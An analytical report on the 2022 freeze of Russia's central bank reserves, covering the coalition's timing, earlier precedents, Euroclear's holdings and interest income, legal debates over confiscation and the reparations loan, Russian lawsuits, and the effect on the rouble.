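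The EU's legal act is harder to time. Peoples Gazette's *Ruble crumbles as EU sanctions Russia's central bank* (2022), which carried a report from the German news agency dpa, puts its publication in "the early hours of Monday". The table lists this as between midnight and 6 a.m. in Brussels. On that reading, the EU's ban came 7.5 to 13.5 hours before Washington announced its own. The Council had already declared its package final on Sunday, as OSW noted, so the 27 governments needed only about a day to get from the joint statement to a finished text.

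The American figure is measured up to 7.30 a.m. on Monday, when reporters were allowed to publish what officials had told them on a call that began at 7.04. One of those officials said the administration had wanted the ban in place "before our markets opened".

Counting announcements instead of laws makes some governments look quicker than they were. Central Banking's *US, EU and UK tighten sanctions as Nabiullina orders massive rate rise* reported on Monday that all three had banned transactions with the central bank, but Britain's ban became law only on Tuesday afternoon. Britain took 67 hours to turn the joint statement into law, the same time the leaders had taken to agree on it after the invasion.

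Officials cared more about acting before markets opened on Monday than about how many hours they took. London's markets opened 100 hours after the invasion. The EU met that deadline with two to eight hours to spare. The American order came five and a half hours after London's markets opened, but before New York's did.

The weekend helped the coalition. If Russia had invaded on a Monday and the coalition had acted at the same pace, Russia's central bank would have had all of Thursday to move money after the leaders' announcement.

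### Where to start the count

The response took months when measured from the first warnings. Biden's advisers briefed him in the Oval Office in mid-October 2021, according to Jones (2026) in *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College Press. Drawing on intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images, they described a winter attack on several fronts, including an air assault on Kyiv. The joint statement came about 134 days after that briefing and 17 weeks after the G20 summit where Biden briefed allied leaders. Counted from the earlier alarm of April 2021, the response took ten months.

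The time is slightly shorter when counted from the start of sanctions planning on 25 November, shortly after Yellen's meeting in the Situation Room. The joint statement came 93 days later and the American ban 95 days later.

The allies spent part of that time arguing about whether Russia would invade at all. Biden briefed four European leaders in October, and by Jones's account only the British prime minister found the idea plausible. In mid-November, Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors, and French and German officials questioned why Russia would invade. After about a month of briefings, the two camps agreed that they would all begin planning in case the Americans were right, even if they still disagreed about the intelligence. Jones writes that Paris and Berlin remained unconvinced, so if the allies had waited to agree on the threat, the sanctions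 talks might not have started until the invasion.

The fairest way to time the freeze itself is from the invasion, because the allies had no agreed plan for the reserves on 24 February, whatever a few people in Washington had discussed, and did most of their negotiating after that date. The Financial Times reported 72 hours of diplomacy, but the joint statement came 67 hours after the invasion, so the paper was probably rounding to three days.

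The coalition acted in three days, but its officials had already been on the phone to each other for three months. Its response in 2014 gives a rough idea of how long it might have taken without those calls. The Council of the European Union adopted new sanctions on 31 July that year, 14 days after flight MH17 was shot down. In 2022 it banned dealings with the Russian central bank four days after the invasion began.

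Preparation may not explain the whole difference. The 2014 regulation was new and covered banks, arms and oil equipment, while the 2022 ban added three paragraphs to it. Russia's full-scale invasion was also a greater shock than the loss of an airliner. Still, the response took two weeks in 2014, so public anger alone seems unlikely to explain the four-day response in 2022.

The delay can also be measured from the political decision, to show how long officials needed for the legal work. After the joint statement, the EU took 25 to 31 hours to act, the United States 38.5, Britain 67 and Switzerland 139. SWIFT began disconnecting banks 13 and a half days (324 hours) after the leaders had promised it. Most of that time was the notice period that the EU chose to give.

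### Earlier freezes of state assets

Governments have frozen another state's money many times, usually with the United States acting first or alone.

In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. President Jimmy Carter blocked Iran's official assets ten days later. The White House's *Blocking Iranian Government Property Announcement on the President's Action* (1979) attributed the order to reports that Iran was about to withdraw its funds, rather than to the embassy seizure. Carter may therefore have reacted quickly to the threatened withdrawal, though slowly to the hostage-taking. The New American, a conservative magazine that criticised Carter for waiting, put the assets at $12 billion, but the White House said at the time that it could not yet establish the amount. Carter's order also covered deposits at foreign branches of American banks, so the United States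 could reach some Iranian money abroad without waiting for other governments to pass laws.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 is the closest parallel in its suddenness. President George H. W. Bush signed two executive orders that day, one blocking Iraq's government assets and the other Kuwait's. The second was meant to keep Kuwait's foreign investments, commonly estimated at around $100 billion, out of Iraqi hands. Four days after the invasion, UN Security Council Resolution 661 required all member states to cut off funds to Iraq.

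In Libya the trigger was an uprising that began with protests in Benghazi on 15 February 2011. Ten days later, President Barack Obama blocked the Libyan government's assets, including the central bank's, and the US Treasury soon reported that it had immobilised at least $30 billion. The UN Security Council had frozen the assets of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and some of his family by 26 February, but it added the central bank only on 17 March, 30 days after the first protests.

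The Congressional Research Service cited two more recent precedents when it assessed the Russian freeze. In one, the Bank of England had refused to let Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, withdraw gold worth between $1 billion and $2 billion. That dispute had no single starting point, but the United States sanctioned Venezuela's central bank 84 days after recognising Maduro's rival Juan Guaidó as interim president on 23 January 2019.

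The other precedent was Afghanistan. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, and within about two days the United States had put a hold on Afghanistan's reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, worth about $7 billion. Biden did not sign a formal blocking order until 11 February 2022, 180 days after Kabul fell. In the meantime, the New York Fed could decline to act on the Taliban's instructions because the United States had not recognised them as the government. Russia's central bank had the same governor before and after the invasion, so custodians could not refuse her instructions by citing doubt about who was in charge.

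| Case | Trigger | Time to first government freeze | Who acted | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1979 | Embassy seizure; later, reports of a withdrawal | 10 days from the seizure | United States | $12bn |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1990 | Invasion | Same day | United States; all UN members required to act after 4 days | $100bn (Kuwait) |
| Libya, 2011 | Uprising and crackdown | 10 days | United States; UN action on the central bank after 30 days | At least $30bn |
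| Venezuela, 2019 | Disputed presidency | 84 days for US central bank sanctions | United States; Bank of England separately withheld gold | $1bn–$2bn (gold in London) |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | Taliban takeover | About 2 days | United States | $7bn |
| Russia, 2022 | Invasion | About 4 days | 29 countries on the first day | $300bn |

A single government can act faster than the coalition did, but it can also be much slower. The times in the table seem to depend more on the trigger than on how many governments took part. The two fastest freezes followed the sudden capture of a country. The crises in Libya and Venezuela developed gradually, so leaders had no obvious moment to act.

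Russia's invasion was one of the sudden cases. The coalition's freeze came two to four days slower than those of Kuwaiti and Afghan assets, but it covered about three times as much money as Kuwait had abroad and more than 40 times as much as Afghanistan had in New York. The political decision was also harder. Bush was protecting Kuwait's assets from Iraq, and few people objected. Blocking the reserves of a nuclear power with a functioning government risked retaliation and damage to the dollar's reputation.

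### Whether acting together cost time

Six countries issued the joint statement with the European Commission. Japan joined it on 27 February, according to US Trade Monitor's *Western countries pledge sanctions related to SWIFT & Russia's Central Bank* (2022). On Monday 28 February, bans or freezes applied in 29 countries: the 27 EU members, the United States and Canada. Japan and Britain brought the total to 31 on Tuesday, and Switzerland made it 32 on Friday. The think tank Bruegel (2022) also listed Australia as having blocked the reserves by 7 March.

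In principle, the United States could have acted on the first day. Biden's executive order already covered an invasion, and OFAC issued two other directives under it on Thursday 24 February. A ban that day would have come nearly four days before Directive 4, but it would have covered only Russia's dollars, and Russia would have had all of Friday to move its euros, pounds and yen. Waiting for the rest of the coalition delayed the ban but made the freeze several times larger.

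The United States was not ready on Thursday. According to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022), officials were still deciding what form its ban would take on Saturday evening.

The Europeans caused some of the earlier delay. EU members failed to agree on the next round of sanctions at their summit on Thursday and again at their foreign ministers' meeting on Friday, according to Agence Europe's *EU adopts additional sanctions against Russian regime*. By Saturday they were waiting for Yellen, who was going through the details in Washington. Negotiation between the allies probably took no more than a day or two of the 105 hours, and the US government needed part of that time to reach its own decision.

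Once the leaders had agreed, acting together slowed the freeze in another way, because each jurisdiction had to write its own rule. The freeze was not complete until every jurisdiction where Russia held a lot of money had its rule in force. The coalition took 134 hours, counting until the last G7 member had a ban in force.

### The slower work on coal and oil

The same governments took longer to stop buying Russian fuel. Canada, which hardly needed Russian crude, announced a ban on it on 28 February, four days after the invasion. The United States banned Russian oil, gas and coal on 8 March, after 12 days. The EU, which depended far more on Russian fuel, did not propose a coal ban until 5 April, after evidence emerged of atrocities in the suburbs near Kyiv that Russian troops had occupied. Agence Europe reported that on the day the freeze took effect, the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep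 Borrell, warned that Europe must be ready to pay the cost of sanctions now or pay "a much bigger price in the future".

| EU measure | Days from invasion to adoption | Days from invasion to taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dealing with the central bank | 4 | 4 |
| SWIFT ban on the first seven banks | 5 | 16 |
| Coal import ban | 43 | 167 |
| SWIFT ban on Sberbank | 99 | 110 |
| Ban on crude oil arriving by sea | 99 | 284 |
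| Ban on refined oil products | 99 | 346 |

The EU thus took about 70 times as long to stop imports of Russian seaborne crude as to stop transactions with the central bank. It exempted pipeline oil because Hungary would not agree otherwise, and it did not ban Russian gas that year.

The order of the measures fits the idea that governments act quickly when the cost to themselves is small or distant. The EU banned Russian coal before oil, which was harder to replace. It kept Sberbank, which handled energy payments, on SWIFT until it was ready to give up most of the oil. Every measure in the table needed the agreement of all 27 governments, so the veto alone cannot explain why some took days and others months. The veto let Hungary hold out over oil, but Hungary could also have vetoed the freeze and did not.

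The reserves and the oil trade also differed in ways unrelated to Europe's costs. The freeze depended on surprise, because Russia could move its deposits. An oil ban still hurts if announced in advance, although Russia used the months it had to find buyers in Asia and ships to carry the oil. Refineries need time to find suitable crude elsewhere. Singh's fear that an embargo would increase Russia's income was also a legitimate reason to wait. Some of the delay was probably sensible, but the table cannot show how much.

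The response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is a counterexample. Four days after the invasion, Resolution 661 banned imports from both countries, including oil, although both were large oil exporters. The governments that voted for it expected to pay more for fuel, and they did. But Saudi Arabia and other producers had spare capacity and soon replaced most of the missing oil, whereas Europe in 2022 could not quickly replace the Russian gas that came through fixed pipelines. Governments may act more slowly when they expect a shortage than when they expect only higher prices.

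These findings come from one coalition in one war. The six EU measures were not independent, since leaders who had just agreed to one had to consider its costs when they discussed the next. The comparison with earlier freezes adds only five cases, and the United States led or acted alone in most of them. The evidence is enough to show that two or three dozen governments can act within days, and it gives some reason to expect them to be slower when a measure threatens their own supplies. There is too little evidence to estimate how much slower, or to separate the effect of cost from that of urgency.

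## Finding the money and keeping it frozen

When the coalition governments banned dealings with Russia's central bank, they did not know how much of its money their own banks and custodians held. The EU took 15 months to count the amount held in the EU.

Financial institutions had to comply with the bans, so their staff had to find the central bank's accounts. An account in its own name was easy to spot, but bonds that another bank held on its behalf were harder to find.

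Euroclear, which makes sure that the seller of a bond gets the cash and the buyer gets the bond, did most of this work. After the freeze it separated the Russian funds in its books and invested them cautiously, according to *The Euroclear Saga* (Balliauw, 2026), a study for the Egmont Institute, a Brussels think tank. Russia's central bank had about €185 billion there, less than 0.5% of the €38 trillion in securities that Euroclear held for its clients in early 2024.

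### Counting what the freeze had caught

When the EU freezes the assets of a named person or company, banks must report what they have frozen. Neither the EU's ban on transactions with Russia's central bank nor Washington's Directive 4 included such a duty. Published figures could not make up for the missing reports, because they did not show which custodians held its bonds.

In February 2023 the Council of the EU added the missing duty to report the central bank's assets. Anyone in the EU who held them, including the European Central Bank, had to report them to a national authority and the Commission by May, even if secrecy rules would normally forbid it, and update the figures every three months. In late May the Commission announced a total of more than €200 billion.

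| Where the central bank's assets are | Approximate amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Euroclear, Belgium | €180bn–€185bn | Kyiv Independent; Balliauw |
| Elsewhere in the EU, including France and Luxembourg | €25bn | Responsible Statecraft |
| Outside the EU: Japan, Britain, Canada, Switzerland and the United States | €80bn | Balliauw |
| Total | €290bn | Balliauw |

The second line is the €210 billion in the EU as a whole minus the €185 billion at Euroclear. Both figures come from Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine. The €80 billion comes from Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, who spoke only of "other countries", but the sums add up if he meant countries outside the EU. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's frozen assets are Europe's hot topic once again* ranks the main holders after Belgium as Japan, Britain, France, Canada, Luxembourg, Switzerland and the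 United States.

An American official said on 26 February 2022 that the freeze would cover "all" of Russia's $630 billion in reserves, but it covered about half, and very little of that was in the United States. Switzerland counted 7.4 billion francs (about $8 billion) in frozen reserves in 2023, and the United States holds less.

Russia's central bank had reported $39 billion of claims on American issuers and banks at the start of 2022, and about $96 billion on German ones, but Germany is not among the main holders of the frozen reserves. Most of those bonds must have been in custody elsewhere, most likely at Euroclear in Belgium. Belgium turned out to matter more to the freeze than all other countries combined.

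Euroclear itself publishes a higher number, because it also counts what it holds for other sanctioned Russians. At the end of September 2026, sanctioned Russian assets made up €204 billion of its €244 billion balance sheet, according to *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (Мамаев, 2026), a Russian state media report on the company's results. A custodian's balance sheet includes its clients' cash but not their securities, so Russian money accounts for more than four fifths of Euroclear's balance sheet even though it is a tiny part of what Euroclear looks after.

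### How bonds turn into cash

Suppose the central bank held €1 billion of French government bonds at Euroclear, paying 1% a year. France still owes the interest, so it sends Euroclear €10 million each year. Before the freeze, Euroclear would have passed this money on to the central bank, but now it credits it to a blocked account. When the bonds mature, France repays the €1 billion. The central bank would normally have used it to buy new bonds, but Euroclear can no longer accept the order, so the money stays in the account as cash.

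Euroclear then deposits the cash somewhere safe. At an interest rate of 2%, it earns €20 million a year. Its contracts do not entitle clients to interest on these balances, so under EU law the income belongs to Euroclear, not Russia. Belgium takes 25% in corporate tax, which leaves €15 million. Under rules that Balliauw describes, Euroclear may keep 0.3% of its net profit for costs and hold back another 10% for the time being in case Russia sues. Those two shares come to about €1.5 million, and the remaining €13.5 million goes to the EU for Ukraine.

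Euroclear earned €2.3 billion on the Russian assets in the first half of 2026 and set aside €1.5 billion for the EU, according to its *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). That is 65% of the earnings, close to the 67% in the example.

| Year | Euroclear's interest on sanctioned Russian assets |
|---|---|
| 2022 | €0.8bn |
| 2023 | €4.4bn |
| 2024 | €6.9bn |
| 2025 | €5.0bn |
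| January to September 2026 | €3.6bn |

The figures up to 2024 are from Interfax (2025) and the later ones from Мамаев. Income rose at first because bonds matured into cash while central banks were raising interest rates. It has fallen since 2024 because rates came down.

The sanctioned Russian assets on Euroclear's balance sheet grew from €193 billion in September 2025 to €204 billion a year later. Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* reports that part of the income goes back into the blocked account. This can account for only a little of the growth, because Euroclear earned about €4.7 billion in those 12 months and nearly all of it went to the EU or to Belgium in tax. Most of the increase must have come from coupons and maturing bonds, so it does not mean that Russia has become €11 billion richer.

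### Who gets the interest

Belgium decided in 2023 to give Ukraine the tax it collected on this income. Coigniez (2026) writes in *Hoe de bevroren Euroclear-tegoeden voor België zowel een zegen als een vloek* that the proceeds can pay for all of Belgium's aid to Ukraine, and calls this a possibly poisoned gift.

The EU claimed the profits in May 2024. Its rules cover any securities depository with more than €1 million of the central bank's assets and apply to profits made since 15 February 2024. Euroclear has paid about €8 billion so far. At first most of this money bought weapons. In October 2024 the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine €45 billion and to use future profits to repay the loan, so that Ukraine would not have to wait for them.

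At the current rate of about €3 billion a year, the profits would take 15 years to repay the €45 billion loan, even without interest. The lenders therefore relied on a freeze that the EU had to renew every six months.

### From six months to no end date

Every January and July, all 27 EU governments had to agree to extend the ban. If any had refused, the ban would have lapsed and the central bank could have asked Euroclear for its money. In 2024 the Commission proposed renewing it every three years, partly to reassure the United States about the G7 loan, but Hungary refused. In January 2025 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, held up the renewal until a few days before the deadline and gave way after the Commission offered assurances about energy supplies.

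No government ever carried out such a threat. But the danger grew as the war went on, because the shock that had united the leaders in February 2022 was fading and each renewal gave a reluctant government something to bargain with. An American peace plan that leaked in November 2025 added a new risk. It would have put $100 billion of the frozen money into US-led projects in Ukraine and given the United States half the profits. If the United States had persuaded one EU government to block the next renewal, the Europeans would have lost control of the money.

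On 12 December 2025 the Council of the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2600, which forbids anyone to transfer the frozen assets back to Russia's central bank and has no fixed end date. The ban stays until Russia ends the war and compensates Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Four EU countries push Brussels to reopen the frozen Russian assets debate* (2026). The Council based the regulation on Article 122 of the EU's treaty, which covers economic emergencies and needs only a qualified majority, so it passed even though Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

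Before the change, a single government could end the freeze by not agreeing to renew it. Ending it now takes a new decision, which usually needs the support of at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. The old sanctions still come up for renewal, but the transfer ban would remain if they lapsed.

Article 122 is an awkward fit for the freeze, because it allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation" and mentions energy shortages. Sanctions normally need unanimity, so critics can fairly say that the majority chose an economic label to get around Hungary. The best answer is that handing some €210 billion to a country waging war next door would damage the EU's economy, and that the EU had already stretched the article to cover emergency measures during the 2022 energy crisis. That answer is plausible, but judges would have to accept a prediction about what Russia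 would do with the money.

### Is the freeze legal?

Under international law, a state's property enjoys immunity in other countries, on the principle that sovereign states are equals and none may judge another. Central bank money gets especially strong protection. A 2004 UN convention, not yet in force, lists it among the property that courts may not normally seize to satisfy a judgment.

Defenders of the freeze reply that immunity restrains only courts. It stops a creditor with a judgment against Russia from seizing assets at Euroclear, but no court ordered this freeze. Yet immunity would give a state little protection if ministers could decree measures that courts may not order even after a trial. The defenders therefore need a second argument that holds even if the freeze does breach Russia's rights.

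That argument relies on the law of countermeasures, which lets a state break an obligation towards another state that has broken the law first, in order to make that state stop and repair the damage. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. A freeze meets the second condition well because a government can lift it, and it is hard to call a freeze disproportionate to an invasion.

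Russia's strongest objection is that the states freezing its reserves, such as Belgium and Japan, were not the ones it invaded. The Commission's rules clearly let the injured state take countermeasures, but they leave open whether other states may do so on its behalf. The coalition answers that every state has an interest in the ban on aggression, and 141 countries voted at the UN in March 2022 to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia could veto any Security Council resolution authorising the freeze, so a rule that only the Council or Ukraine may act would protect the aggressors that are hardest to stop. This is a good argument about what the law should be, and many governments have acted on it, but no international court has confirmed it for central bank reserves.

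The open-ended ban also creates a difficulty because if Russia never pays, it never gets its money back, and a permanent freeze looks a lot like confiscation. But Russia can meet the conditions, at least in principle, and pressing a state to pay what it owes is a recognised purpose of countermeasures. The freeze would be harder to defend if the coalition kept adding conditions or refused to release the money once Russia had met them.

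### Would confiscation be legal?

Confiscation is much harder to fit into the same framework. Once Ukraine has spent the money, nobody can give it back, and taking it gives Russia no reason to change course, because complying would no longer recover it.

Supporters answer that Russia owes Ukraine more than the frozen sum. The World Bank estimated in February 2026 that recovery and reconstruction would cost $588 billion, more than twice the value of the assets in the EU. If the coalition took the reserves and deducted them from that bill, Russia would lose nothing it was entitled to keep. Supporters add that the Commission asked for reversibility only "as far as possible", and that money is easier to repay than almost anything else.

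It is hard to dispute that this is fair, but it has a legal gap. Russia owes Ukraine, but Euroclear owes Russia's central bank, and a debtor cannot normally cancel what it owes because its creditor owes money to somebody else. The World Bank's figure is also an estimate of needs, not a judgment against Russia. An international commission that ruled on Ukraine's claims would fill part of the gap, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has been setting one up. Even then, somebody would have to explain why the commission's awards override the immunity of a central bank's property.

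The United States has gone furthest in law. In April 2024 Congress authorised the president to confiscate Russian state assets in the country, but no president has used the power, and few of the frozen assets are held there.

Belgium also faces a legal risk from an investment treaty that it and Luxembourg signed with the Soviet Union in 1989, which now binds Russia. The treaty protects investors against expropriation and lets them take disputes about it to arbitration. De Wever called this a "Sword of Damocles", according to IISD's *1989 Investment Treaty Complicates EU Plans to Use Russian Assets*. Belgium could argue that a central bank's savings are not a protected investment, and that a freeze is not expropriation because it leaves ownership unchanged. Those defences might succeed, but Balliauw calls such arbitration highly unpredictable.

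### Lending the money instead

In September 2025 von der Leyen proposed a "reparations loan" meant to use the frozen money without confiscating it. American aid had dried up under Donald Trump, and Ukraine expected to run out of money in the spring of 2026. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, proposed lending €140 billion, and von der Leyen later spoke of up to €210 billion, according to *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions about Russian assets* (2026), a Euronews explainer.

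Euroclear would have lent its Russian cash to the EU at no interest instead of keeping it on deposit. The EU would have lent the money to Ukraine, which would have repaid it only after receiving reparations from Russia. Euroclear would still have owed Russia's central bank the full amount, so Russia's claim would not have changed on paper.

Euroclear risked being unable to repay Russia's central bank. If a court or a peace deal released the reserves before Russia had paid reparations, the central bank could demand its money at once, but Euroclear's money would be in Ukraine. Euroclear has about €9.2 billion of its own capital, which would cover about 5% of the central bank's holdings, so somebody had to guarantee the rest. Belgium feared a claim of several hundred billion euros, which Balliauw thinks would in effect have bankrupted the country.

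De Wever told EU leaders in Copenhagen on 1 October 2025 that they were asking Belgium to take risks they would never accept themselves. At a press conference he compared the assets to a goose that lays golden eggs, and said that if Europe was going to slaughter Belgium's goose, "We'll eat all the geese." His conditions were unlimited guarantees, cover for Euroclear if it needed cash quickly, and the participation of every country that held Russian reserves.

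Euroclear also objected to the loan. In November its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned EU leaders that investors might see it as confiscation and demand higher interest from European governments. The European Central Bank shared the concern about investors. In December the rating agency Fitch said it might downgrade Euroclear because of the plan.

The negotiations went badly. On 7 November a senior Commission official accused the Belgians of opposing the loan because they collected tax on the interest, and the Belgians walked out. Von der Leyen then gave the talks to Seibert, who had gone through each country's problems months before the invasion. This time Belgium did not see the Commission's legal texts until 28 November, less than three weeks before the summit that was meant to approve them.

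According to Balliauw, the Commission also misjudged the votes. It took the silence of most governments for support, while De Wever phoned them and found enough opponents to block a majority. The Commission had assumed that Hungary would veto the obvious alternative, EU borrowing on the markets, but when the Belgians asked, the Hungarians said they would let it through if they did not have to pay. Balliauw relies heavily on Belgian sources and is sympathetic to their case, but the outcome supports this part of the account. At the summit of 18 December the leaders dropped the reparations loan and agreed on joint borrowing of €90 billion, which they finalised in April 2026. They kept the option of using the Russian assets to repay it.

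Belgium's critics said it was only fair for Russia to pay, but Balliauw answers that fairness is not a legal defence. Their better argument was that Belgium exaggerated the danger, since the transfer ban adopted six days earlier had made a sudden release of the money unlikely. If the risk was that small, however, an unlimited guarantee should have cost them little. By one account, Euromaidan Press' *Belgium and Germany hold the key to €210 billion in Russian assets* (2026), Germany was the only country willing to share the legal risk. The others' reluctance suggests that they took the risk more seriously than they admitted.

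### The argument returns in 2026

Efforts to use the frozen assets stalled for eight months. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said in February that officials had done "no work" on the matter since December. On 18 August Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, said during a visit to Kyiv that Belgium could support using the assets if Europe shared the risks, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Belgium open to using frozen Russian assets to help Ukraine* (2026). Six days later a senior EU official saw no interest among governments in reopening the question, as The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026) reported. On 27 August Sweden, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain asked the Commission to reopen it.

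In their letter, they referred to "using" the assets but did not say how. President Volodymyr Zelensky had identified a $27 billion gap in Ukraine's finances for the rest of 2026. Luxembourg, which also holds Russian reserves, said it was open to pragmatic solutions if there was a "solidarity mechanism".

The Dutch government had signed the letter, but its foreign ministry acknowledged that there had been no progress by December, according to Фенин (2026), in *Вести счеты*, an article in the Russian daily Izvestia. *«Вогнемет» від бельгійського прем’єра*, by Абрамович, reports that the Commission has meanwhile been preparing a new scheme to find €70 billion for Ukraine for 2027 without the Russian assets. The United States has not given up its own plans for the money. Мамаев cites a Financial Times report that it had proposed that the EU unfreeze part of the assets.

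### Russia goes to court

Russia has brought many cases in Belgium to free the assets, and the Kyiv Independent reports that all have failed. It has had more success in Russia, where the central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court in 2025 for about €200 billion, or 18.2 trillion roubles. The court ruled for the central bank on 15 May 2026, and an appeal court upheld the ruling on 16 July. Another Moscow court rejected a further complaint from Euroclear in October, according to Коммерсантъ's *Суд в Москве отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд* (2026).

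Euroclear rejects the Russian courts' jurisdiction. It says that the claim has no merit and that EU law does not recognise such claims. A Moscow judgment therefore cannot unblock the account in Brussels, but it can do harm elsewhere. At the end of 2025 Euroclear's clients had about €16 billion stuck in Russia, which Russian courts can reach, and the central bank could ask a court in a country friendly to Russia to enforce the judgment against Euroclear's assets there.

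On 23 July 2026, a week after the appeal ruling, the EU changed its sanctions rules to deal with that second danger. European courts can now forbid a claimant to seek enforcement of Russian judgments outside the EU, according to Коммерсантъ's *ЦБ РФ требует изъять документы Euroclear из-за подозрений в сговоре с ЕС* (2026). How well such an order works depends on the penalty for disobeying it. Russia's central bank has little reason to fear a fine from a Belgian judge, although the judge might be able to collect it from the money the bank already has in Belgium. A court in Dubai or Hong Kong would also be free to ignore the order.

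On 17 September the central bank challenged the EU regulation that prevents it from recovering the €200 billion, according to *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In November its lawyers told the commercial court in Brussels that "miraculous changes" had appeared in the rules over the summer that addressed points they had raised in earlier proceedings. They suspect that Euroclear helped write the changes. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports that they want a bailiff and a computer expert to secure any evidence at Euroclear's headquarters, with a penalty of €500,000 for each day of delay, up to €10 million.

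Even if the lawyers are right, Euroclear had good reason to ask the EU for protection, because it faces a €200 billion claim for obeying EU law. Proof of such contacts would embarrass Euroclear but would not by itself make the regulation invalid.

So far the cases have cost Euroclear money without threatening its survival. Direct costs from the sanctions and Russia's response were €146 million in the first half of 2026. In July Fitch confirmed Euroclear's AA rating with a stable outlook and called the legal and liquidity risks from the central bank's assets remote over the next 12 to 18 months. Seven months earlier, Fitch had been considering a downgrade because of the proposed loan. The Brussels court has scheduled pleadings on the documents for February and March 2027.

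## Whether the freeze achieved its aims, and at what cost

The freeze has held for almost five years and Russia is still fighting in Ukraine, but ending the war was not the only purpose of the freeze. In the joint statement, the coalition promised only to stop the central bank from using its reserves to undermine other sanctions. In 2024, Singh gave a longer list of aims. Before the invasion, officials hoped that the threat of sanctions would prevent it. Once it had begun, they wanted to raise the immediate cost of the war, weaken Russia's military power over several years and deter other aggressors. Supporters later added that the frozen money would give the coalition something to bargain with.

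### Deterrence

The coalition never openly threatened to freeze Russia's reserves before the invasion, so the freeze could not have deterred it. Singh says that neither the markets nor the Kremlin expected the freeze. The invasion is therefore not evidence about whether an open threat would have worked.

The freeze may still deter other governments from starting wars, though nobody can observe the wars they decided not to start. A government planning a war now knows that its reserves abroad could be frozen, and can either drop the plan or move the money first. Moving it is harder for a large holder. *Implications of the Confiscation of Russian Sovereign Assets* (Hilgenstock, Risinger and colleagues, 2025), a report from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, puts China's reserves at about $3.5 trillion. That is more than ten times what Russia lost, and few markets outside the coalition could absorb such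 a sum.

Singh argues that the right comparison is with the next best policy, not with the world before the invasion. This is a fair test, although it suits an official defending a policy that did not end the war. Applying this test means working out what Russia would have done with the money.

### The run on the rouble

The freeze did the most damage in its first weeks. On Monday 28 February 2022 the rouble fell at one point by almost 30% against the dollar in trading abroad. That morning the central bank raised its policy rate from 9.5% to 20%, which rewarded people for keeping roubles in the bank but made borrowing much more expensive. The government ordered exporters to sell 80% of their foreign earnings for roubles. Over the following days the central bank restricted withdrawals from foreign-currency accounts and charged a fee for buying foreign currency.

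A central bank with usable reserves might not have needed most of this. *Sanctions and the Exchange Rate* (Itskhoki and Mukhin, 2025) cites data showing that in February and March, Russian households added $20 billion to their holdings of foreign cash and foreigners took $100 billion out of Russian bond and equity funds. The frozen $300 billion would have covered the total more than twice over.

The rouble had begun to fall on the day of the invasion, and the sanctions on banks gave people further reason to sell it, so the freeze did not start the panic on its own. But it took away the usual remedy, which is for the central bank to buy roubles with its foreign reserves, and so achieved the narrow aim in the joint statement.

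### How Russia replaced the money

The rouble returned to its pre-war level within weeks, and by June it had gained another 30%. On 10 June the central bank cut its policy rate back to 9.5%.

Trade explains most of the recovery. Before the war Russia exported about $35 billion of goods a month and imported about $30 billion, by Itskhoki and Mukhin's figures. From February to June 2022, high energy prices lifted exports to about $50 billion a month. Imports fell to $17 billion in April, as Western companies stopped selling to Russia and a weak rouble made foreign goods expensive. Exporters were bringing home far more dollars than importers were spending. The controls also stopped households from hoarding as much foreign currency as they wanted.

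The monthly trade surplus thus rose from about $5 billion to about $33 billion. At that rate, Russia would have earned another $300 billion in nine months. The surplus soon shrank because energy prices fell and importers found new suppliers and routes. Even so, Itskhoki and Mukhin judge that Russia's trade earnings that year outweighed the harm from the latest round of financial sanctions.

### What a model of the rouble shows

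Itskhoki and Mukhin built a model to separate the effect of the freeze from everything else that happened in those months. It assumes that Russian households cannot move money across the border. In a shorter article (2022), they explain that Western sanctions left foreign banks hardly able to trade roubles, while Russia's own controls kept its residents out of foreign markets. In the model, foreign currency therefore comes only from exports and reserves, and Russians use it either to buy imports or to save. The exchange rate moves until the supply of foreign currency matches demand. The model takes Russia's domestic output as given.

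Once any panic has passed, the quantity of imports that the country can afford each year is:

C = (X + 0.04F) / P

Here X is export earnings, F is the country's foreign assets and P is the price of imports. The 0.04 is the yearly return on the assets, which the country can spend without running them down. A freeze lowers F. On $300 billion, the lost return is $12 billion a year. Before the war, Russia earned that much from exports in about ten days.

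The model treats the frozen sum as roughly a year's worth of trade, so imports have to fall by about 4%. It also assumes that Russians buy 1.5% fewer imports for each 1% that the rouble falls. A 2.7% fall in the rouble would therefore reduce imports enough, and the paper reports 3%. The rouble's actual fall was many times larger.

Most of the crash came from the rush into foreign currency. In the model, a government can respond to such a rush in three ways:

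- It can sell reserves. Savers get their dollars, and neither the exchange rate nor imports have to change.
- It can do nothing. The rouble then falls until people buy fewer imports, and the export dollars left over gradually build up the savings they wanted.
- It can tax or restrict saving in foreign currency. This protects the rouble and imports, but savers go without the dollars.

The first option is the best for Russian households, and the freeze removed most of it. Russia ended up with a mixture of the other two. Itskhoki and Mukhin think this indirect effect was probably much larger than 3%, but they do not give a figure. They estimate that the rouble would have fallen another 10% if the central bank had sold no reserves.

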